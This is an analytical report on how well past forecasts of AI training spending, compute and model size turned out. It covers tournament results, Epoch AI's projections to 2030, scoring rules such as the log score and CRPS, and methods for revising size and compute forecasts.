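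Forecasters also argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would let developers build bigger models without spending more. Some suspected that researchers had been "showing off" and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. Running an experiment for more than a few months seemed unwise, which might limit how much anyone could spend on one. Later systems might also consist of many separately trained parts, so total spending could grow while each experiment stayed small.

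Shortly after Hoffmann and colleagues published their results on Chinchilla, one team concluded that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would not have enough data to train well. It predicted that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", which had 70 billion parameters. If the leaked figure for GPT-4 is right, it had about 26 times as many total parameters as Chinchilla.

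The main arguments for high spending were that rich companies would compete with each other and that AI would earn money developers could reinvest in training. Some forecasters thought a government might launch a project like the Manhattan Project, particularly if the United States and China competed over AI. One allowed for explosive economic growth driven by AI itself, after which almost any level of spending would be possible.

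### How the spending forecasts turned out

Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 by August 2022. If so, spending had passed the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 before the tournament closed. OpenAI had not yet announced the model, so the forecasters could not have looked this up. But the question covered unreleased models, and Cotra had argued that the most expensive of these might cost two to eight times as much as published ones. Hadshar found no sign that the tournament's forecasters had considered this.

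Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so the outcome for 2024 must be estimated. Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, used about 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4. It would have cost $125 million at GPT-4's cost per operation, or about $85 million after allowing for a year of improvement in chips. The figure for the end of 2024 was therefore probably at least $85 million, which is above even the superforecasters' typical 95th percentile of $70 million. The same method gives roughly $400 million for Grok 4 in 2025, well above their 95th percentile for 2030.

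Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 was too high by a factor of about 2.5. The superforecasters' forecast of $42 million for that year was too low by a factor of nine. Cotra had become less confident by 2022, when a fall in technology shares made a billion-dollar run seem less likely. In 2023, Hadshar guessed $650 million and expected both forecasts to be wrong, but Cotra's to be closer.

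If the superforecasters started from $10 million in late 2022, as one team did, their error came from a starting value five times too low and from expecting fast growth to end in 2024. Their growth rate up to then was reasonable, since reaching $35 million by the end of 2024 takes growth of about 1.8-fold a year, close to the twofold growth implied by the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4. Starting from $50 million and growing 1.8-fold a year until 2030 would have given about $5.5 billion instead of $100 million.

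The discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts less accurate, since their final answers were lower than their first ones and further from the truth. Discussion cannot reveal a fact that nobody on the panel knew, such as the cost of GPT-4, but a confident explanation of why spending had levelled off can still persuade people.

Other results from the tournament support the same conclusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and AI experts gave 24.6 percent. Over the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Combining their answers improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat that rule.

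The tournament is good evidence that these forecasters underestimated AI in 2022, but weaker evidence that forecasters should always presume exponential trends will continue. The same forecasters were far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, where the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the amount captured in 2024. The simple rule also did better because some questions were about things that change slowly.

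### A slowdown predicted in 2022

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, made the most detailed early case that growth in training compute would soon slow. Researchers at OpenAI had found that the compute used in the most demanding training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extrapolated this trend until it gave absurd results.

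At the prices Google charged for its processors, continued exponential growth would bring the cost of the largest training run to $3.5 billion by October 2022, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory. The cost would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion, by May 2023 and the GDP of the United States by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, passing US GDP would be delayed only until May 2027.

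A calculation based on chip supply led to a similar result. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI processors a year, a figure they thought too high. If the trend continued, a model finished in December 2025 would need all the processors in those data centres for three years. Even if the true number were ten times their estimate, the trend would reach that point in December 2026.

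Lohn and Musser's third limit was coordination between processors. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor, and a single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG was spread over 280. Each processor had to pass its results to others, which caused congestion that grew worse with scale. They thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts they cited doubted that developers could split the work much further.

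Lohn and Musser were right about the trend they tested. If it had continued from the end of 2021, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 900 times as much as Grok 4. But compute still grew more than fourfold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, so a forecast that it would stay at GPT-3's level would have been too low by a factor of about 1,600. "Slowdown" describes that growth correctly, but the word could easily lead a forecaster to expect a plateau. Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow "rather than end abruptly".

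Lohn and Musser also estimated the cost of a model with 100 trillion parameters, using a formula that OpenAI had derived in 2020. Training would occupy 83,000 processors for a year and cost over $2 billion. Their figures imply about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used slightly more than that in 2025, but it probably has only around 3 trillion parameters. By the later rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a dense model with 100 trillion would need 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times the compute their figures imply.

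### Money, chips, power and data until 2030

Epoch AI considered the same kinds of limits and reached a very different conclusion. In 2024, it judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, which would be as large a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. In *AI in 2030* (2025), it went further and argued that training compute would likely keep growing four- to fivefold a year. The largest models of 2030 would then use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025.

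Some of the disagreement between the 2024 analysis and the tournament's forecasters is only apparent, because they addressed different questions. The analysis covered what developers could do if they were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not examine in depth whether they would be. The tournament's forecasters predicted what somebody would actually spend. A forecaster can therefore believe that a huge training run is possible and still expect that nobody will pay for it.

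The figures also measure different costs. Epoch AI estimates that the machines a leading developer uses for training in 2030 will cost about $200 billion, but that any one model will cost billions, because the developer uses the same machines for many purposes over several years. A forecaster who takes the $200 billion as the price of a training run will find the projection absurd. The estimate for a single model is in line with the $5.5 billion from extending 1.8-fold growth.

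Leading developers' revenues had been tripling each year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year while chips deliver 49 percent more compute per dollar each year, spending on compute has to roughly triple each year, and revenue can just keep up. If revenue only doubled each year and spending followed it, compute would grow threefold a year. The forecast therefore depends on whether customers keep finding new uses for AI worth paying for. Epoch AI lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from the trend.

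The supply of chips, which the same analysis covers in a footnote, may be the tightest limit. The largest training runs used about 2.5 percent of the computing capacity of the world's leading AI chips in 2025, and that capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year. Over five years, capacity would grow 64-fold and the largest run 1,000-fold, so the run would need about 39 percent of the world's capacity. If capacity instead grew 2.6-fold a year, the more recent rate, the share would be 21 percent. A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer, but it would still have to outbid its rivals and take machines away from paying customers. Compute for the largest run can therefore grow faster than chip capacity until about 2030, but not for much longer.

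**Power.** The power needed for the largest training runs was growing 2.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach gigawatts by 2030, close to the average demand of a large city. All AI data centres together would use only 1.2 percent of the world's electricity on this trend. The difficulty is getting so much power to one place in time. Developers can reduce this difficulty by dividing a training run among several sites, but they then face the coordination problem that worried Lohn and Musser, over greater distances.

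Epoch AI reports that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year and that good human-written text was becoming scarce. It expects images, video and model-generated text to fill the gap. In 2022, the tournament's teams had also predicted this shortage, but they underestimated how much text developers would find. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 24 times as many tokens as Chinchilla.

**Returns to scale.** Even affordable growth will stop if it no longer improves the product. One team in the tournament suspected that companies had spent too little before 2020 and were now reaching diminishing returns. Returns have always diminished by the usual measure, since even a tenfold increase in size cuts the loss only modestly. Investors care about how much customers will pay for the improvement, and up to 2025 their customers' spending tripled each year. Reasoning models also gave developers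 a new use for compute when enlarging their models had become less attractive.

Google DeepMind, which commissioned *AI in 2030*, has an interest in people believing that growth will continue, although Epoch AI states that the report's conclusions are its own. Evidence since then supports those conclusions so far. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model...?* (2025) opened in September 2025, Grok 4 held the record at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hardware-based estimate for Anthropic's Mythos, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is 2.6 times as high and would already pass the question's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed fivefold annual growth in November 2026. However, one more year on the trend is weak evidence about 2030, because the limits on money and chips tighten with every year of growth.

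### Growth in compute without growth in size

Even someone certain that compute will grow 4.5-fold a year cannot infer how fast models will grow, because that depends on how developers divide the increase between larger models and more data. The table applies four possible divisions over three years, starting from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters and assuming that the ratio of total to active parameters stays the same.

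| How developers use the extra compute | Growth in size per year | Growth in three years | Kimi K3's successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on more data, to keep running costs down | None | None | 2.8 trillion |
| Data keeps growing 2.7-fold a year | 1.7-fold | 4.6-fold | 13 trillion |
| Equal growth in data and size | 2.1-fold | 9.5-fold | 27 trillion |
| All on size, because data runs out | 4.5-fold | 91-fold | 255 trillion |

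The largest result is 91 times the smallest, although all four rows assume the same growth in compute. The tournament team that expected a shortage of data to lead to smaller models assumed that developers would respond by spending less on compute. If developers keep spending, the same shortage can lead to much larger models. A forecaster who cites limited data as a reason for a low size forecast should say how they expect developers to respond.

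None of the four choices comes close to the Metaculus median of 1 quadrillion parameters. Reaching it from 2.8 trillion in three years takes 357-fold growth, or about sevenfold a year. Developers starting from an unreleased model with 10 trillion parameters would have to put all their extra compute into size to reach only 0.9 quadrillion.

The compute requirement makes the same point. The next table applies the earlier formula for sparse models, with 30 total parameters for each active one:

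| Metaculus forecast, November 2025 | Compute needed | Compared with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile, 190 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 0.7 times |
| Median, 1 quadrillion | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 20 times |
| 75th percentile, 7 quadrillion | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 1,000 times |

The 25th percentile is within what Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. For the median to be within it too, a developer would have to use far less training data or train a model with about 600 total parameters for each active one, which is 20 times the ratio in today's largest open models.

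Metaculus users do not seem to expect unusual growth in compute before 2030. In October 2025, on a question beside RyanBeck's, 21 forecasters expected a model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by May 2029. That is also about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, reached a year or so earlier than in Epoch AI's analysis. By the same formula, the model would have 224 trillion parameters. The forecasters expected compute to grow another hundredfold by June 2032 and a further hundredfold by March 2034, so their forecast growth speeds up after 2032, when a chip shortage should be slowing it. This makes most sense if AI systems have by then begun to automate research and chip production.

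Different people may have answered the two questions, so the forecasters didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Still, the compute forecast is close to Epoch AI's, while the size forecast is more than four times what that much compute would produce. The most likely explanation is that many forecasters count models like BaGuaLu. They may be right to do so under the wording of the Metaculus question, since a research team could build a quadrillion-parameter model just to demonstrate a training system. The quadrillion-parameter forecast is not evidence that useful models will grow faster.

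## Scoring and revising size forecasts

Once the true figure for 2030 is known, we can score a forecast that gave a median of 35 trillion parameters. The scoring rule must treat errors as ratios and account for how sure the forecaster was.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

The simplest score is the distance between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. If the largest model turns out to have 20 trillion parameters, forecasts of 10 trillion and 40 trillion both miss by a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude. Measured in parameters, the low forecast misses by 10 trillion and the high one by 20 trillion, which gives forecasters a reason to aim low.

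This score doesn't account for the range around the median, so a confident forecaster and an unsure one can get the same mark. The log score does account for it, and higher scores are better. For numerical questions, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score as the natural logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the outcome. On a logarithmic scale, density is the probability per order of magnitude around a given size.

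Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 35 trillion and a bell-shaped distribution on the logarithmic scale. One has a narrow 80 percent range of 22 to 54 trillion, and the other a wide one of 9 to 132 trillion. Their scores are

score = −ln(s) − 0.92 − d² ÷ (2s²)

where d is the distance from the median to the outcome in orders of magnitude, and s is the standard deviation, 0.15 for the narrow forecast and 0.45 for the wide one. If the largest model has 70 trillion parameters, d is 0.30. The narrow forecast then scores −1.04 and the wide one −0.34, because the wide one gave the outcome twice the density. Other outcomes would give these scores:

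| Largest model of 2030 | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 35 trillion | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| 70 trillion | −1.04 | −0.34 |
| 175 trillion | −9.88 | −1.33 |

The narrow forecast wins if the outcome is within a factor of about 1.7 of the median. Beyond that its score falls very quickly.

The log score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Many plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, someone who knows that a die has a 17 percent chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5 percent.

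Metaculus measures density relative to a flat forecast, which spreads its probability evenly over the question's scale and so scores zero. On a scale from 1 trillion to 1 quadrillion parameters (three orders of magnitude), this adds ln 3, or 1.10, to every score in the table. With an outcome of 70 trillion, the narrow forecast would score 0.06 and the wide one 0.75, so both would beat the flat forecast. Metaculus also adds a small uniform amount to every forecast to prevent extreme scores. With an outcome of 175 trillion, this would keep the narrow forecast's score from falling below about −4.6.

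The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which uses the whole distribution, not just its density at the outcome. It takes the probability the forecaster gave to a result below each possible threshold, compares that with what happened, and averages the squared differences. Lower scores are better. CRPS penalizes confident mistakes less heavily. In the 175-trillion case, the narrow forecast has a CRPS of 0.61 orders of magnitude and the wide one 0.47.

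### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes fall inside their 80 percent ranges 80 percent of the time, inside their 50 percent ranges half the time, and so on. Calibration is easy with very wide ranges, so a good forecaster also needs ranges narrow enough to be useful. The log score rewards both calibration and narrow ranges.

One resolved question provides little evidence about a forecaster's calibration. Suppose an organiser thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be calibrated or badly overconfident, meaning that their "80 percent" ranges contain the outcome only half the time. The first outcome has a 20 percent chance of falling outside the range if the forecaster is calibrated and a 50 percent chance if they are overconfident. If it does fall outside, overconfidence is then 2.5 times as likely as calibration. Ten misses in 20 independent questions would make it about 87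 times as likely.

Luck can still affect a forecaster's score even over dozens of questions. In an analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its community forecast, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. It then simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities, which scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

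Errors on questions about model size are strongly correlated. If a developer releases a 50-trillion-parameter model in 2028, everyone who expected slow growth will be wrong about 2028, 2029 and 2030, but those three errors will say little more about their calibration than one would. Organisers who want to measure calibration should add questions whose errors have different causes, such as the number of active parameters in the largest open model, the amount of its training data and the price of running it.

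### Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus tournament

The closest track records are for forecasts on AI questions other than parameter counts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. The questions covered scores on machine-learning benchmarks, the number of papers in various subfields, economic measures such as the value of technology companies, and computing hardware.

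Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of papers. The hardware questions covered graphics chip performance per dollar and the total speed of the world's top 500 supercomputers, so the results do not conflict with the tournament in which both groups greatly underestimated the size of the largest training run.

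The mean log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. About 70 percent of the forecasts scored better than a flat forecast. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, which is a sign of overconfidence. Scores did not improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question.

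Prieto later wrote that the biggest errors in the hardware forecasts came from a temporary rise in chip prices, probably caused by post-pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. That weakens the case for a lasting bias. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, objected that the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed over a year before they resolved, which is unusual there. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat. Within the tournament, though, forecasts on questions with longer waits did not score worse, so the waiting time may explain only part of the gap.

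Mühlbacher also pointed out that beating a flat forecast 70 percent of the time is better than it sounds. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a flat one only two times in three, because it gives less probability to totals such as 2 and 12.

In Metaculus's own analysis of 88 numerical AI questions, the ordinary community forecast had a CRPS of 0.096, while a flat forecast would have had 0.172. The weighted version, which also makes the community forecast more extreme, did worse than the ordinary one, at 0.103. Weighting therefore gave no gain on numerical questions, which include those about model size. Metaculus staff attributed the worst results to overconfidence that the adjustment increased.

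### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters in its 2025 follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

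On AI benchmarks, the experts did better. These are the probabilities each group gave to the progress that occurred:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives −1.55 for the experts and −2.60 for the superforecasters, which means the experts typically gave the actual result almost three times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one test than to four. On this evidence, an organiser choosing a panel to forecast model size could reasonably lean slightly towards machine-learning experts.

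The follow-up also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Accuracy in forecasting model size in 2027 may therefore be a poor guide to who is right about 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending track records to distant questions as an open problem. It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate calibration records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

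### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI reviewed what 421 people had predicted for the end of 2025. On benchmarks, their medians were mostly close:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% | 70% |
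| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The ranges were too narrow for revenue and slightly too wide for three of the benchmarks. Each percentage comes from more than 100 people, but they were all forecasting the same outcome, so the 58 percent could reflect one surprising year as easily as a habit of overconfidence.

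The revenue question shows how to split a forecast error into its sources. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on old data for OpenAI, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the correct one. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, the product of 1.36 from the outdated starting figure and 1.40 from underestimated growth. Someone who looked only at the total error would have attributed all of it to growth.

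Forecasters who stayed close to the volunteers' medians would have done worse in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd had forecast for the LEAP panel that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it passed $100 billion in July. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so the article is less systematic than a tournament, but the misses are large.

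In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored the scenario it had published in April 2025, *AI 2027*, and found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. That figure is an average over categories. The average over the 15 individual predictions is higher, at 75 percent, because seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 percent. The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69. Such a tally cannot show calibration, because it counts a miss on an unlikely prediction the same as a miss on a nearly certain one.

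Forecasters have often underestimated what AI can do and what it earns, but these records are not a reason to raise size forecasts, because models can improve without growing. In 2022, forecasters who extended the trend in model size overestimated size by a factor of more than a thousand. The overconfidence that Prieto found does apply to size forecasts, and is a reason to widen their ranges in both directions.

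### When to change a forecast

The AI Futures Project describes its method of revision in four steps: write down a concrete trajectory, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and speed up or slow down the rest of the trajectory. A forecaster of model size can revise the starting size, the growth factor and the stopping date separately, because different events bear on each.

| Event | What to change | How far |
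|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes the size of a new record holder | Starting size | All the way, counting growth from the new date |
| Someone estimates the size of a closed model | Starting size | Part of the way, depending on the estimate's error |
| Models grow faster or slower than forecast for a year | Growth factor | A small part of the surprise |
| Developers change the balance between size, data and sparsity | Growth factor | Recalculate it from training compute |
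| Investment, chip supply or power supply changes sharply | Stopping date | According to how much likelier the event was if growth is about to stop |
| A model scores well on a benchmark, or a developer announces a plan | Usually nothing | — |

To estimate the size of a closed model, the forecaster should weight each source by the inverse of its squared error on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the current estimate for the largest model is 4 trillion parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude. A fact-recall test then gives 12 trillion, with a 90 percent range of a factor of three either way, or a standard deviation of 0.29. The new estimate gets 32 percent of the weight, which moves the starting size to 5.7 trillion. An even smaller move would be sensible, because different versions of that test have given sizes that differ by a factor of six for the same model.

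Revising the growth rate calls for more caution because an error in it compounds. The median forecast rises from 4 trillion parameters at the end of 2026 to 35 trillion at the end of 2030, which implies 1.72-fold growth a year and 6.9 trillion at the end of 2027. If a model with a published 10 trillion parameters holds the record at that point, it exceeds the forecast by a factor of 1.45, or 0.16 orders of magnitude. The error could have three causes. The starting estimate may have been too low (standard deviation 0.2), 2027 may have been an unusual year (0.2), or the long-run growth rate may be higher than the forecaster thought (0.1).

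The forecaster divides the surprise among the causes in proportion to their squared standard deviations. These are 0.04, 0.04 and, for growth, 0.01, so growth accounts for one-ninth of the surprise, or 0.018 orders of magnitude. That raises the annual growth factor from 1.72 to about 1.8. Starting from 10 trillion, the forecast for three years later is then 58 trillion, compared with 51 trillion if the growth factor were left unchanged. Someone who attributed the whole surprise to growth would assume 2.5-fold growth a year, the rise from 4 to 10 trillion, and forecast 156 trillion.

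These figures assume that growth lasts until 2030. Suppose the forecaster also gave a 20 percent chance that growth would stop at the end of 2028, leaving the largest model at 18 trillion. The weighted geometric mean of 58 and 18 trillion is then 46 trillion. Suppose several developers now cancel large data centres, and the forecaster judges this three times as likely if growth is about to stop as if it isn't. The odds of a stop rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43 percent, and the central forecast falls to 35 trillion. This is the same as the original forecast but for different reasons, so the record of a revision should include all three inputs and the date.

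*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a real example of such a revision, though for AI's ability to write software. It tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. New data led Kokotajlo to shorten the doubling time of that length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten it to 4.5. After seeing a particular model, Kokotajlo also lowered the task length required for AI to replace human programmers from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because the update lists the changes separately, a reader can calculate that the lower requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate, and can reject that change while accepting the rest.

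Forecasters can also react too strongly to one event. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 percent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2 percent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement. Forecasts made afterwards were slightly too high. Part of the jump came from a difference in measurement, since Epoch AI, whose figures later decided the question, never got o3 above 18.7 percent. Forecasters of model size face the same risk when a developer's announced total includes a component that the question excludes, such as a memory module.

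### Forecasting training compute instead

Training compute is a better forecasting target than model size when a decision concerns chips, electricity or the cost of training, or when the largest models are likely to be closed. Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from a developer's hardware even when they know nothing about the model's size. Decisions about memory or stored knowledge still require the total parameter count.

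The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, with separate answers for American and other developers. A model in any field counts, from language to biology. If the developer gives no figure for training compute and Epoch AI has stopped making estimates, the administrators consult experts.

The administrators ignore the confidence grade that Epoch AI attaches to each estimate, so a speculative estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP would resolve the question as Yes, even though the true figure would be only slightly more likely than not to have passed the threshold. They will also void the question if it emerges that a model published before September 2025 had already passed the threshold, so forecasters have to consider what developers had done in secret as well as what they will do next.

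Estimates of compute depend on uncertain inputs. The formula 6ND uses the active parameter count, which developers of closed models withhold. Estimates from hardware depend on how long the chips ran and how much of their capacity the developer used. The figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos assumes three months at 40 percent of capacity. Two and a half months at 30 percent would give 0.8 × 10²⁷, below the threshold. The AI Futures Project had the same difficulty when it graded *AI 2027*. Its best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, but it described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

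For compute, as for size, a question that asks for a number is more informative than one that asks whether a threshold will be passed. *AI 2027*, as quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027*, forecast that the leading company's newest public model in late 2025 would be trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list at the time was Grok 4's, at half that. The forecast would have been wrong on a yes-or-no question, but it missed by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, a far smaller error than in most compute forecasts made in 2022.

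Size forecasts are most useful when they also forecast compute and state how to convert one to the other. Suppose the largest training run of 2030 uses 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, as forecast, but the largest model has 14 trillion parameters instead of the predicted 35 trillion. The forecaster then knows that the forecast of compute growth was right and that developers used more of the compute on data or reinforcement learning than expected.
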